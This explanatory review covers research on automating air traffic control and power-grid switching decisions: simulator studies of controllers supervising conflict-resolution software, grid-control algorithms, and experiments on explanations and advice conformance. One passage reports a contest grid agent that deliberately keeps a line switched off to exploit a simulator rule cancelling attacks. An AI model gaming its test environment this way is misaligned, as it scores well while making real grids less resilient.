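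### Research on an easier job

Carvell and colleagues offer a broader explanation for why half a century of research has not produced automated decisions. They think researchers simplify air traffic control to suit the technology they want to use, and so build software that does a different job. Kent and colleagues mention studies that assume perfect information and aircraft that can manoeuvre without limits. They also describe learned agents that make constant tiny changes to heading or speed, far more than a controller could read out over the radio or a pilot could follow.

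Hawk and Falcon's results support part of this diagnosis. A benchmark that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect safety score, but the assessor failed them. This doesn't prove that the mismatch has kept such software out of control centres, because cost, certification or legal liability could have stopped a good agent too. The researchers also have a reason to favour this diagnosis, since they are promoting an exam as the remedy.

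Some simplifications are reasonable. Mallard's lanes make the task much easier, but Europe and the United States are already moving real traffic onto similar fixed routes, where the simplified problem would be much closer to the real one.

Grid researchers make similar simplifications. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports promising results on a grid with five buses, or connection points, but says such a small system does not fully reflect the complexity of a real grid.

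### Why the grid search is hard

Grid size matters so much because each additional substation multiplies the number of possible layouts, as the Dutch example with the solar parks showed. Inside a substation, lines, power plants and consumers connect to metal bars called busbars. With two busbars, operators can split the connections into two groups, which changes how power flows through the surrounding network.

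Take a substation with ten connections. Each can go on either busbar, which gives 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 arrangements. Swapping the two busbars makes no electrical difference, so half of these are duplicates:

2<sup>10</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>9</sup> = 512.

Three such substations have

512<sup>3</sup> = 134,217,728

combinations, or about 134 million. At one second per simulation, testing them all would take more than four years. Equipment limits and safety rules exclude many of them, but a plan for a whole day multiplies the number again. Choosing one of 20,000 permitted layouts for each of 24 hours gives more than 10<sup>103</sup> possible plans.

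No computer can test every possible layout one by one, so software has to narrow the search, either by learning which layouts tend to work or by using the structure of the problem.

### Results on simulated grids

Much of the research uses Grid2Op, simulation software in which a software agent tries to keep a grid running through line failures and changes in demand and weather. The French grid company RTE used it for a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, which began in 2019.

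The smallest contest grid is now close to solved. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) describes tests on this grid, which has 14 substations and 405 possible switching actions, or 203 without mirror-image duplicates. Each scenario lasts 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks. The grid ran for an average of 10.5% of that time before failing when the agent did nothing, compared with 98.43% under the best agent.

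The agent is modelled on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. When a power line nears its limit, the agent simulates an action, follows the grid until the next critical moment, and tries another action there, building a tree of possible futures. It then chooses the action that keeps the grid running longest. A neural network can learn from these choices and guide later searches, but this guidance added little. A version without it lasted 7,220 steps, compared with 7,250 for one with it, and needed less training. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, and that search and knowledge of the physics may matter more.

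A larger test supports the same conclusion. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a program entered in a 2026 contest on a 118-bus grid. The program has no learned decision rule. It uses quick approximations to pick out promising actions, including changes to power plants and batteries, and simulates each one 10 minutes ahead before choosing. It completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios. This is a strong contest result, but a control room could not accept a program that failed to keep the grid running in 9% of difficult periods.

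One of its tactics also shows how a simulator can reward the wrong behaviour. The contest software attacks the grid by disconnecting lines, but it cancels an attack if any line on that region's target list is already out of service. The program therefore deliberately keeps one such line switched off in each region. Krame Kadurha and colleagues say this works only because of the contest rule. On a real grid, a storm can still bring down lines when one is already out, and the missing line would usually make the grid less able to withstand the next failure.

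### Results on Dutch grid data

Tests on data from TenneT come closer to the real task. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 1,659 substations and hourly records of supply and demand. The software had to plan the grid's layout for each hour of the next day, meeting the N-1 rule while changing the layout as seldom as possible.

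The system works in two stages. An agent trained by reinforcement learning first proposes a layout for each hour. A planning program then looks for the best time to switch layouts if the operator allows one change, then two, and so on, giving the operator a set of plans to choose from. This takes 4 to 7 minutes. To keep the search manageable, the researchers limited it to about 100,000 preset layouts, each altering at most three substations.

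The researchers trained the agents on 50 days. On 31 other days from the same period, the software always found at least one plan without overloads. On 181 later days, it succeeded more than 75% of the time. The second figure is the better guide to daily use, because a grid company plans for days that come after its training data. A failure here is less serious than in the contests, since the operator can still pay power plants to change their output. The software also did better than a few fixed layouts chosen by experts, but the researchers did not compare it with what operators would have done each day.

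Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, found all the best plans for one very congested day. They judged plans by the worst line loading, the number of changes, how complex the layouts were and the hours spent away from the normal layout. TenneT had already identified these criteria for GridOptions, its planning tool.

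Their method takes advantage of operators' preference for few changes. A plan with five changes divides the day into six blocks, and there are only 33,649 ways to place five changes among the 23 boundaries between hours. The program can search each block separately for the layout with the lowest peak loading, because the worst loading of the day is the highest of the six peaks. The number of layouts to check is therefore the sum of the numbers for each block, not their product. Once a computer had calculated the flows for all 252,094 layouts, the search took less than three minutes.

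The researchers also ran an evolutionary search, a method from the same broad family as Falcon's, on the same data. In 30 minutes, it found no plan that removed all the overloads. The exact method found several, including one that needed only a single layout change. An operator who had seen only the evolutionary results would have had no sign that these plans existed, and might have concluded that switching couldn't solve the problem and paid power plants instead.

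A lack of good algorithms no longer explains very well why engineers search by hand for day-ahead switching plans. The remaining doubts are about whether the algorithms' plans would work in practice. Both Dutch studies used a simplified calculation that ignores voltage problems. Groeneveld and colleagues also treated the forecasts as exact, tested a single day, and did not include the heavy calculation of flows in their three minutes. Someone still has to check each plan with a full model and change it when the sun is stronger than forecast.

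### When many users have the software

All these tests put one program in charge of one sector or one grid. Software that works well alone could still cause trouble when many organisations use it. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, used simulations to look for such an effect and reported the results in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025). The "operators" in their simulations are companies that generate power and companies that buy it on behalf of consumers, not control room staff.

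Each company in the model repeatedly chooses how much to produce or consume. Its payoff *u* depends on its own costs or benefits, with a large penalty if total supply and demand do not match. It chooses action *a* with probability

exp(*T* *u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*T* *u*(*a*′)),

where the sum covers all the actions *a*′ open to it. A high *T* makes it choose the best action nearly every time, and a lower *T* means more bad choices. Companies with AI can choose from all possible actions, while the others consider only small changes from what they are already doing.

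With few AI users, total welfare climbed and then stayed high. As their number grew, more runs fell to a much lower level of welfare and rarely recovered. According to Tapia and colleagues, the system "performs well until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold." The cause was the AI users' wider choice of actions. Unlike companies limited to small steps, they occasionally made a bad move too large for the others to offset.

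RAND's summary for general readers overstates how far this finding applies to real grids. It refers to simulations of "a working power grid" and describes companies without AI as struggling to understand the AI users' moves. The model has only random choices from longer or shorter lists, and nothing in it represents that struggle. The study tested three other advantages that AI might bring: acting more often, losing contact less often and choosing the best action more reliably. None of these caused the decline. The researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they started from, and they call their work exploratory.

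The result is therefore weak evidence about AI but a reasonable warning about large, uncoordinated actions. When Tapia and colleagues also restricted the AI users to small steps, the simulations settled at a stable level, though it was lower than in the best runs with a few unrestricted users. A grid company that tested such software only on its own network could not see the effect.

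## Simulator experiments and surveys on automated advice

Air traffic researchers have put controllers in simulators and given part of the job to software to see how the controllers respond. A controller may follow wrong advice, ignore good advice or stop watching the aircraft that the software handles, and testing the algorithm by itself can't reveal these effects.

### Software that solves conflicts in heavy traffic

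NASA's Ames Research Center in California has tested software that finds conflicts between aircraft and solves most of them without asking the controller, so that a sector can take more aircraft than its controller could keep track of. The software calculates a new path and sends it straight to the aircraft over a digital data link. If the new path would cause too much delay or too large a change of route or height, the controller decides instead. When a conflict is less than three minutes away, a separate emergency program calculates a turn for one or both aircraft. Controllers supervise the software, guide aircraft around storms and keep arrivals on schedule.

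In an early evaluation with up to three times as much traffic as there was at the time, controllers and software solved over 98% of conflicts in normal operation, but a little over 75% of those that the researchers had scripted to appear at short notice.

*Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, Homola and colleagues, 2011) describes a longer test with fifteen active and recently retired controllers and supervisors. After three days of training, the participants worked four three-hour runs, in one-hour shifts with half-hour breaks. Each run had 2,216 or 3,060 aircraft, and traffic density was on average about twice the normal level. One sector at times held more than 60 aircraft, where the usual limit is 18.

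The researchers arranged the traffic so that aircraft would have come too close 1,450 times if nobody had intervened. Aircraft lost separation 42 times, a small share of the planned conflicts, but that is one loss every 17 minutes across the eight sectors, far too often for real airspace.

Most of the causes lay with the software. In 64% of the losses, it had detected the conflict at the last minute or not at all, and in 24% an earlier emergency turn had led to a new conflict. Controllers' errors and clashes between a controller's solution and the software's each contributed to 12%. Some losses had more than one cause. In 33 of the 42 cases, at least one aircraft was climbing or descending, which makes its path harder to predict. Controllers were no longer responsible for looking for conflicts, so nobody was systematically searching for those the software missed.

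Workload depended little on the number of aircraft but rose with storms and tight arrival schedules, which people still had to handle. Controllers called the quiet periods "dull and boring" and the busy ones "pretty intense", so the software had taken over much of the steady work but had not removed the busy periods. Controllers did their own tasks less well during those periods. With growing storms and heavy arrival traffic, aircraft spent 325 minutes in bad weather, about half the time they would have spent there without rerouting. With lighter arrival traffic, the share was 29%. The time in bad weather was partly due to the forecasting tool, which treated storms as fixed in size.

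Prevot, Mercer and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance*, add that the team gave controllers some tasks only to find out whether they would accept the work. The division of work in 2010 was therefore partly an experiment, and the team later improved the software.

A follow-up in 2012 went much better. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) describes six 40-minute runs in which five controllers each ran one sector, again at about twice normal traffic. The software could now make larger changes on its own, but controllers saw a conflict up to two minutes before the software was allowed to act. They could also type a two-letter command to stop it from sending instructions to a particular aircraft.

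Aircraft lost separation only twice, both times because of mistakes in running the simulation. One person playing a pilot failed to follow an instruction, and one traffic scenario contained an error. At the 2010 rate, the five sectors would have seen about nine losses in those four hours:

42 / (12 × 8) × (4 × 5) ≈ 8.8.

The two tests used different airspace and traffic, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is large. Still, 20 sector-hours without a loss is a short record. If losses happen at random at an average rate of λ per sector-hour, the chance of seeing none in that time is e<sup>−20λ</sup>. That chance is still 5% when λ is 0.15, so the runs cannot rule out an average of one loss every six or seven hours in each sector.

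The five controllers used the same software in different ways. The controller of sector 38 solved many conflicts before the software had started on them, often blocked it from acting, and never liked its emergency turns. The controller of sector 49 left most conflicts to the software and never rated the workload above 2 on a six-point scale. This controller also had more time and space, and few climbing or descending aircraft. Each controller stayed in one sector, so the effects of personal style and traffic are hard to separate. But the controller of sector 59 also worked passively, even though aircraft took about as long to cross that sector as sector 38. This controller wrote that "the hardest part will be to keep the controllers engaged".

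Neither simulation included a complete failure of the software, which is when controllers' engagement matters most. With 60 aircraft in a sector meant for 18, even a fully alert controller couldn't have taken over. The Ames results therefore support the claim that people and software can handle much more traffic together while the software works, but they provide no evidence that people could back it up at that traffic level.

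### Aids that miss conflicts, and aids that people ignore

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested a more modest aid with experienced controllers. It pointed out conflicts and left the solution to the controller. When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. When it was imperfect, they detected one particular conflict better without it.

The result fits the lumberjack effect and strengthens the case for it because the participants were professionals, although the result covers only one type of conflict. The aid only analysed the traffic, so it took over less of the work than decision support would.

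People can also fail to use an aid that would have helped them. In *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, Borst, Westin and Hilburn (2012) tested a display that marks, on a ring around each aircraft, the headings that would lead to a conflict. Three retired controllers and two aerospace students used it to guide traffic in a simulator running at four times normal speed. The students kept all aircraft apart, while the controllers had losses of separation in half of their scenarios.

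The controllers were sceptical of the display, and the researchers suspect that they relied on their own judgement instead. That may be right, but the comparison also favoured the students, who already knew the display and had sharper screens that made distances easier to judge. With five participants, the trial is better evidence that experts may distrust a new tool than that students can outperform them.

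### Giving whole flights to the software

All these designs divide the work by function. Software performs one step, such as finding or solving conflicts, for every suitable aircraft, and the controller does the rest. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) argue in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* that this pushes people into supervising. If the software proposes a solution, the controller has to check it, which may take as long as finding one. If the controller only watches, skill and awareness fade, as Bainbridge warned.

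Their alternative is to divide the work by flight. The software takes full charge of some aircraft while the controller performs every step for the others, so the controller keeps practising the whole job. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and part of Germany, is developing its ARGOS system along these lines.

The weak point is what the researchers call a mixed conflict, between one of the controller's aircraft and one of the software's. Suppose the software handles a share *p* of the flights, chosen without regard to which ones will meet. The chance that a given conflict is mixed is then

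2*p*(1 − *p*).

If software and human controllers each handle half the flights, half of all conflicts involve one flight from each group, and the share falls to 18% if software handles 90% of flights. An even split therefore produces the most conflicts in which each side needs information about the other's plans, unless the split accounts for which flights will meet.

De Rooij and colleagues tested the idea with six controllers from Maastricht. Each worked a 90-minute run with 15 to 30 aircraft in the airspace at any time. The software could change only an aircraft's height, and it solved conflicts among its own flights. The controller was responsible for conflicts between the software's flights and their own. Each controller saw a different suggested division of flights, based for example on height changes or on the area of airspace, but could ignore it and move flights to or from the software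 whenever they wanted.

Most of the controllers ignored the suggestions. Together they kept flights under their own control for only 23% of the flight time, yet they issued 51% of the instructions. They often took a flight for less than a minute, gave it a shortcut that the software couldn't give, and handed it back. The software therefore controlled many aircraft without reducing the controllers' work proportionately, and workload ratings did not fall as its share of the flights rose.

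The controllers knew they were still responsible for the software's flights, but all six said they paid less attention to them. Overall, they felt the automation had somewhat reduced their awareness of the situation. The one mixed conflict that set off a last-minute alert surprised the controller, because the software's aircraft had come out of "a sea of blue aircraft" (blue marked delegated flights). One incident is little evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows how a controller can lose track of part of the traffic while actively controlling the rest.

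De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, then tested whether a better division of flights between controllers and software would help. Fourteen Maastricht controllers, with 6 to 33 years of experience, each worked the same 25 minutes of traffic twice. They could not change the division, which gave the software about half of the flights. In one run, the software took flights that changed height by less than 5,000 feet, along with arrivals and departures at Amsterdam. In the other, a program predicted which flights would come near each other and assigned both flights in each pair to either the controller or the software.

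Last-minute conflict alerts went off eight times, for eight different controllers, and always in the run that divided flights by height change and traffic stream. If both divisions had been equally risky, the chance of all eight falling in the same run would have been under 1%. But most of the alerts came from one situation, in which the software brought Amsterdam arrivals down late, into the path of a westbound flight. Under the agreements between real control centres, those arrivals would already have been lower. The experiment therefore mostly repeated one conflict instead of sampling different ones, and part of the fault lay in software that did not account for the local rules.

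Other measures were consistent with this. When the division kept interacting flights together, controllers used the tool that predicts how close two aircraft will pass less on mixed pairs and more on pairs of their own aircraft. Eye tracking suggested that they also looked mainly at areas with their own traffic, while under the other division they often looked at the software's aircraft too. Nine of the 14 controllers preferred the division that kept interacting flights together, two preferred the other, and three had no preference. The gain in efficiency was tiny, only a few miles out of about 13,400 flown in total.

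Dividing aircraft cleanly between controllers and software reduces interference because controllers can concentrate on their own aircraft, but it also means they know less about the software's aircraft if they suddenly have to take those over. Dividing the work by function instead risks giving the controller a shallow picture of every aircraft. De Rooij and colleagues make a good argument that work on whole flights keeps skills in use, but neither Delft experiment included a run with the work divided by function, so the two approaches have still not been compared directly.

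Sorting the flights in advance is also difficult. In another of de Rooij's experiments, controllers rated how complex individual flights were. They largely agreed on the simplest and the most complex ones, but a statistical model explained only about 16% of the variation in their ratings. An allocation program could leave flights of uncertain complexity to people, but that would save them less work. *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator* (Verkade, 2026) is about building such a program.

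### What controllers say and what they do

Controllers' acceptance matters for safety as well as industrial relations, since people who distrust a tool may override it when it is right. Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2012) surveyed controllers and described a "tipping point". Borst and colleagues summarise this as the idea that any automated tool has a level beyond which controllers' acceptance quickly drops. In the survey, the drop came where decisions pass from the controller to the software.

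Before their run, the six Maastricht controllers gave answers consistent with this. Most said they trusted automation, but they felt strongly that a human should be in charge. They were willing to share or hand over routine tasks and long-term planning, but wanted to keep short-term decisions. After ten minutes of training, they had very little trust in the software they were about to use. During the run, they let it control aircraft for more than three-quarters of the flight time, and by the end most of their trust had returned.

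One explanation is that controllers dislike automated decisions in the abstract and change their minds once they see good ones. Another is that the experiment never took them past the tipping point, since they chose which flights to delegate and could take any of them back at once. The second explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets, because the survey asked controllers whether software should decide, while the simulator let them choose when it could.

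The participants also had less to fear than in a real control room, because the researchers had programmed the software to be perfect and left out wind and slow pilots, and no passengers were at risk. They were volunteers from a centre that already plans to work this way. When de Rooij later used a fixed division of flights between controllers and the automation, opinions became more mixed. One controller said there was "a lot of trust in the automation between the blue flights" but less when it had to deal with the controller's own. Another completely rejected the idea of working real traffic alongside artificial intelligence.

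Longer experience did not always increase acceptance either. In the 2010 Ames runs, the average rating fell from 7.15 out of 10 in the first hour to 6.56 in the third. The researchers asked participants who had little to do whether they would rather do some of the software's tasks themselves. About half of the 33 answers named at least one such task, most often approving climbs and descents, followed by solving short-notice conflicts. In 12 of 13 answers, participants with too much to do wanted the software to put aircraft back on course after an emergency turn.

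In 2012, by contrast, the Ames controllers reported more confidence in the tools as the wider study went on. The tools were also becoming more capable, so practice may not explain all of the change. All five still said that controllers and software should share the work of detecting conflicts, choosing solutions and carrying them out. Together, the answers suggest that controllers will give up many routine decisions if they can step in when they want to. This is more encouraging for designers than a fixed limit on automation would be, but it leaves open whether people step in at the right moments.

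### What short simulations leave out

The longest of these runs lasted three hours, and de Rooij's 14 controllers had ten minutes of training. Two of them said they hadn't known enough about what the software could do. Some of their surprise and distrust might disappear with practice, but over-reliance may take months of good performance to develop. A short test could therefore make software look both less acceptable and safer than it would be in service.

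Skill loss is slower still to develop, and none of the experiments measured it. The closest evidence de Rooij and colleagues cite is that controllers reported their skills had eroded during the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was little traffic. This supports the idea that practice matters, but the cause was a lack of aircraft rather than automation, and the evidence is the controllers' own impression.

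Participants also know that something is likely to happen. Borst and colleagues told theirs that a conflict could occur in each scenario. In the 2024 Delft experiment, a researcher watched each controller and asked them to explain their actions, which probably kept them more attentive than a quiet night shift would. These questions help researchers learn how controllers think, but make it harder to find out whether their attention drifts.

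Rare failures make this hard to avoid. Suppose software gets one conflict in 10,000 wrong. Even at the very high conflict rate of the 2010 Ames runs, 1,450 in 12 hours, researchers would wait about 83 hours for a single error:

10,000 / 1,450 × 12 ≈ 83.

To learn anything in an afternoon, researchers have to make the software fail far more often than it would in service, and participants who see it fail will check it more carefully. A fairer test would run for weeks and contain one unannounced failure. Each participant could be surprised only once, so researchers would need many more controllers than the five, six or fourteen in these studies.

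Simplified conditions also affect the results. The Delft simulators had no radio conversations, which normally take up much of a controller's effort, so their workload ratings are a poor guide to workload on a real shift. In the first Delft simulator, aircraft also obeyed instantly. At Ames, every aircraft had modern data-link equipment, and controllers using the design would have a good deal of extra work if many aircraft lacked it.

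None of the participants operated a power grid, so the results apply only in part to grid operators. Over-reliance and loss of awareness come from supervising in general, so there is little reason to expect grid operators to avoid these problems. Dividing the work by flight is harder to copy, because most pairs of aircraft never come near each other, whereas a switching action changes the flows on many surrounding lines at once. If software controlled half of a region's substations and an operator the other half, almost every action on one side could affect the other. A grid company might do better to divide the work by time, with software preparing the next day's plan and operators handling changes on the day. A simulator test of that arrangement would need to include a day when the forecast is wrong and the plan no longer works, and compare operators who received the plan with operators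 who had made their own.

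## Experiments on explanations and operator understanding

Two controllers in de Rooij's second experiment felt they knew too little about the software's advice, and being given the reasons for it might have helped. Designers hope that explanations will lead controllers to accept good advice sooner, notice bad advice and keep their own picture of the traffic. In experiments so far, explanations have helped people answer questions about software shortly after seeing it at work. No published experiment appears to show that explanations help controllers or grid operators take over when the software fails, or that they preserve that ability over months of use.

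### Four things an explanation might improve

Suppose aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north, at the same height and both at 450 knots. Each is 40 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, so they will arrive there together. In just under five minutes, they will be closer than the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles. The software proposes turning A 15 degrees to the right, so that it passes behind B.

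An explanation may make the controller like the software's advice more, which a questionnaire can measure, and may lead the controller to accept it more often, which the simulator can log. It may also help the controller predict what the software would do, such as whether it would still turn aircraft A to the right if a third aircraft were following aircraft B. It may help the controller catch a wrong proposal, or handle the traffic alone when the software stops.

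Controllers can like and accept automated proposals more while catching fewer of the faulty ones, yet studies often treat liking and acceptance as signs that controllers could also catch errors. Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them faulty (all figures here are invented). Without explanations, a controller accepts 80% of the good proposals and 3 of the faulty ones. With explanations, the controller accepts 95% of the good ones and 6 of the faulty ones. Overall acceptance rises from about 80% to 95%, but twice as many errors get through.

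Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the ability to tell good from bad from the general readiness to say yes. It measures the ability as

*d*′ = *z*(share of faulty advice rejected) − *z*(share of good advice rejected),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Without explanations, this controller's *d*′ is *z*(0.70) − *z*(0.20) ≈ 1.37. With them it is *z*(0.40) − *z*(0.05) ≈ 1.39, which is almost the same. The explanations have made the controller more willing to accept advice but hardly any better at judging it.

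*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviews experiments with members of the public in which explanations did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. The experimenters thought this was because participants paid little attention to the reasons. In other studies Miller cites, people became overconfident even when the explanations contained no useful information. Making people commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation reduced over-reliance slightly, but participants liked this method least, and their overall results did not improve significantly. Miller also lists a few studies in which explanations did help, so the effect probably depends on the task and the kind of explanation.

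### Reasons worked out after the decision

Reinforcement learning often produces a decision rule made up of thousands of numbers that nobody can read as reasons, so researchers have to work out an explanation afterwards. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) does this for an agent that steers one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. At each step the agent can turn the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, or keep it straight. The agent's network is small but still has about 17,800 adjustable numbers.

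The network gives each possible action a score *Q*, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. The explanation is a bar chart of how strongly the highest score would respond to a small change in each input *s*:

saliency = ∂*Q*<sub>max</sub> / ∂*s*.

On a sample flight, the bars for the no-fly zone were tallest while the aircraft passed it, and the bar for the destination was tallest afterwards. For aircraft A and B, such a chart might have a tall bar for B's position and shorter ones for A's heading and A's distance from the exit.

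Mehmeti and colleagues did not test these charts on controllers. They present the charts as a preliminary step and plan to add other kinds of explanation. A controller who doubts the right turn wants to know why it is better than a left turn or a climb. However well it is drawn, the chart only ranks the inputs, and it could look much the same whichever way the software turned A.

A chart can also be plausible and wrong. In the experiment as described, the no-fly zone was always in the same place, so the network never had to learn how moving it would change the outcome. The sensitivity of the network's score to the zone's coordinates may therefore be a poor guide to how it avoids the zone, even though the bars rise when a person would expect them to. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, repeat a more general warning that an after-the-fact explanation may not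 match what the original software does. They also cite the advice to prefer software that people can inspect directly for high-stakes work. A controller who checks the software's advice against a mismatched explanation could be misled in the cases where checking matters.

The charts may still help developers, who can compare thousands of them and look for odd patterns, but controllers need an explanation they can check against the traffic.

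### Displays of safe headings and speeds

A different approach is to show the limits that any solution must respect. Borst and colleagues built their solution space diagram this way. Imagine a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B, and draw two lines from A that just touch it. If A's motion relative to B points between those lines, the aircraft will come too close. A and B are 56.6 miles apart, so each line makes an angle of

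arcsin(5 / 56.6) ≈ 5.1°

with the direct line from A to B. Because the two aircraft fly at the same speed, turning A by an angle *θ* turns its relative motion by only half as much. A therefore has to turn by more than about 10 degrees, and the closest distance after the turn is

56.6 × sin(*θ*/2).

A 10-degree turn leaves 4.9 miles of separation, just under the minimum, and the proposed 15-degree turn leaves 7.4. These figures ignore the time A takes to turn. The controller's screen shows a ring around A with a forbidden band about 20 degrees wide, and the proposed heading lies outside that band. A left turn of 15 degrees would be just as safe, with A passing in front of B. A fuller version of the display also covers speed. Here it would show that A has to slow down by more than 70 knots to solve the conflict without turning, which is rarely practical at cruising altitude.

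The display shows the traffic rather than the software's reasoning, so it works with any source of advice, including a learned program that nobody can interpret. Controllers can also use it to keep finding solutions themselves, which is probably the best reason to expect it to preserve their understanding.

But the display is reliable only if its predictions are right. The version in these experiments left out altitude changes and assumed that aircraft would keep flying straight. If B is about to turn, a heading outside the forbidden band may still be unsafe. If the advice is based on the same wrong prediction, the display will show it as safe, and the controller will see two tools agree because they share an error.

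Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, compared the ring with the fuller display in a test with nine Swedish trainees. The trainees said the fuller display helped them understand why the software proposed a solution, but they also found it more cluttered. They accepted 13 of 18 advisories with each display, so the better understanding they reported had no visible effect on acceptance, though a test this small could have missed one.

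*Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* adds to such a display the constraints that guide a route-planning program. In a test with ten participants, showing more of these constraints significantly increased both actual and perceived understanding of the program's decisions. Starting with the goal of the system and then adding the physical details worked better than the reverse order.

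Some of the sceptical retired controllers in the earlier trial repeatedly steered aircraft through the display's red zones. One was certain the aircraft would stay far enough apart, but created several extra conflicts.

*Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) reports that the Maastricht control centre nevertheless introduced a display of this kind, called LORD, in 2024. Zou and colleagues have built a route-planning program around the same picture, so it searches for routes in a form that controllers already know. It finds a route in under 4 milliseconds on average, fast enough for controllers to try out ideas as they work. The researchers have not yet tested whether controllers understand the program's choices better.

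### Understanding an algorithm without watching traffic

Zou and Borst measured understanding most directly. Their 40 participants were staff and students in Delft who were not experts in route planning. Each studied one of two algorithms that find a path around obstacles. Theta\* searches a fixed grid and straightens its path as it goes, while Informed RRT\* tries random points. The display began with basic information and added more of the algorithm's inner workings in four further steps. At each of the five levels, participants answered the same eight questions and rated their confidence.

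| | Correct answers, lowest level | Correct answers, highest level | Confidence (0–100), lowest level | Confidence, highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta\* | 32% | 54% | 58.5 | 75.2 |
| Informed RRT\* | 47% | 63% | 57.3 | 72.8 |

Two of the questions were true or false and the other six had four possible answers, so someone guessing every time would average about 31%. The Theta\* group therefore started no better than guessing and got about two more questions right by the end. All participants saw the levels in the same order and could revise their earlier answers, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

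However, Zou and Borst found that participants' confidence tended to rise for wrong answers as well as right ones. Part of the display also misled some participants. It coloured whole grid squares to mark the points that Theta\* had examined, and these participants concluded that the algorithm examined the entire square. They changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing more information, although the display accurately recorded the search.

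Control room operators also have very little time to study a display. Participants learning Theta\* spent an average of about 47 minutes on the questions, while the controller in the earlier head-on example had about two minutes to decide. Zou accepts in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* that time pressure and workload may limit the value of transparency during operations. It therefore makes sense to use training to teach operators how an algorithm works, and to show them on the job only what is unusual about the current case.

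The study also does not measure the awareness and skill needed for a takeover. A person could answer all eight questions about Theta\* correctly and still not know that B is about to descend.

### Advice in the controller's own style

If controllers have little time for explanations, software could instead propose what they would have done anyway. Researchers call this conformance. For aircraft A and B, the software would suggest a right turn to a controller who normally sends one aircraft behind the other, and a left turn to a colleague who prefers to send it in front.

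Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this with sixteen experienced controllers, who first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios running at four times normal speed. A couple of weeks later, the controllers saw the same traffic again, with the map rotated and the exit points renamed so that they wouldn't recognise it. What appeared to be a computer aid then proposed a solution and gave them 15 seconds to respond. The advisories actually replayed human solutions, half of them the controller's own earlier solution and half a colleague's different but workable one.

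Across 512 advisories, the controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They responded to their own in an average of 4.9 seconds and to their colleagues' in 5.9.

The colleagues' solutions were safe, so the gap of 18 percentage points shows that controllers reject usable advice partly because it doesn't match their own style. Conformance can reduce these rejections. But the experiment included no faulty advice, so it didn't test whether controllers catch errors. Westin warns that controllers can accept and trust a conformal system regardless of its reliability. If the software has the wrong speed for B, a controller who always passes behind may accept a faulty right turn because it looks familiar.

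One sign of this danger is that controllers accepted 74.6% of the advisories in busy traffic but only 57.0% in quiet traffic. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, conformance would increase acceptance most in busy traffic, when controllers check the advice least.

The controllers also rejected a quarter of their own solutions. Westin later found that controllers who faced the same conflict four times usually stuck to the same broad choice, such as passing in front or behind, but varied details such as the size of the turn. Controllers may also have regretted some of their recorded solutions. In the test with trainees, the fuller display seemed to encourage them to change speeds more often, so their recorded solutions may no longer have matched how they would work with it. A change of display could therefore make a stored personal style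 out of date.

In a smaller experiment by the same group, five controllers received advice that supposedly came either from a person or from a machine. They slightly preferred the human adviser in questionnaires, but their acceptance of advice in the simulation showed no such preference.

### Personal advice and explanations together

The European research project MAHALO combined conformance and transparency in 2022. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that proposed headings for two of those conflicts, each repeated nine times.

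The advice followed the controller's own style, the average style of the group, or an optimised solution that ignored controllers' preferences. It appeared as a line showing the new heading, as a line with the solution space diagram, or with both the diagram and text giving the distance at which the aircraft would pass. Each controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display for each conflict.

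The benefit of personal advice was inconsistent. For one Swedish conflict, controllers agreed more with the personal and group advice than with the optimised advice. For one Italian conflict, they preferred the optimised advice and rated it as closer to their own way of working than the advice meant to copy them. The project had too little data to train a separate model for each person, so the researchers worked out each personal style from six repetitions of a conflict, across which most controllers had varied their solutions. MAHALO is therefore a weak test of perfectly personal advice, but a realistic test of what a control centre could build from limited records.

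Adding explanations had no significant overall effect, and the patterns that did appear often went against expectations. For the other Italian conflict, agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell as the display showed more information, while agreement with the group advice rose.

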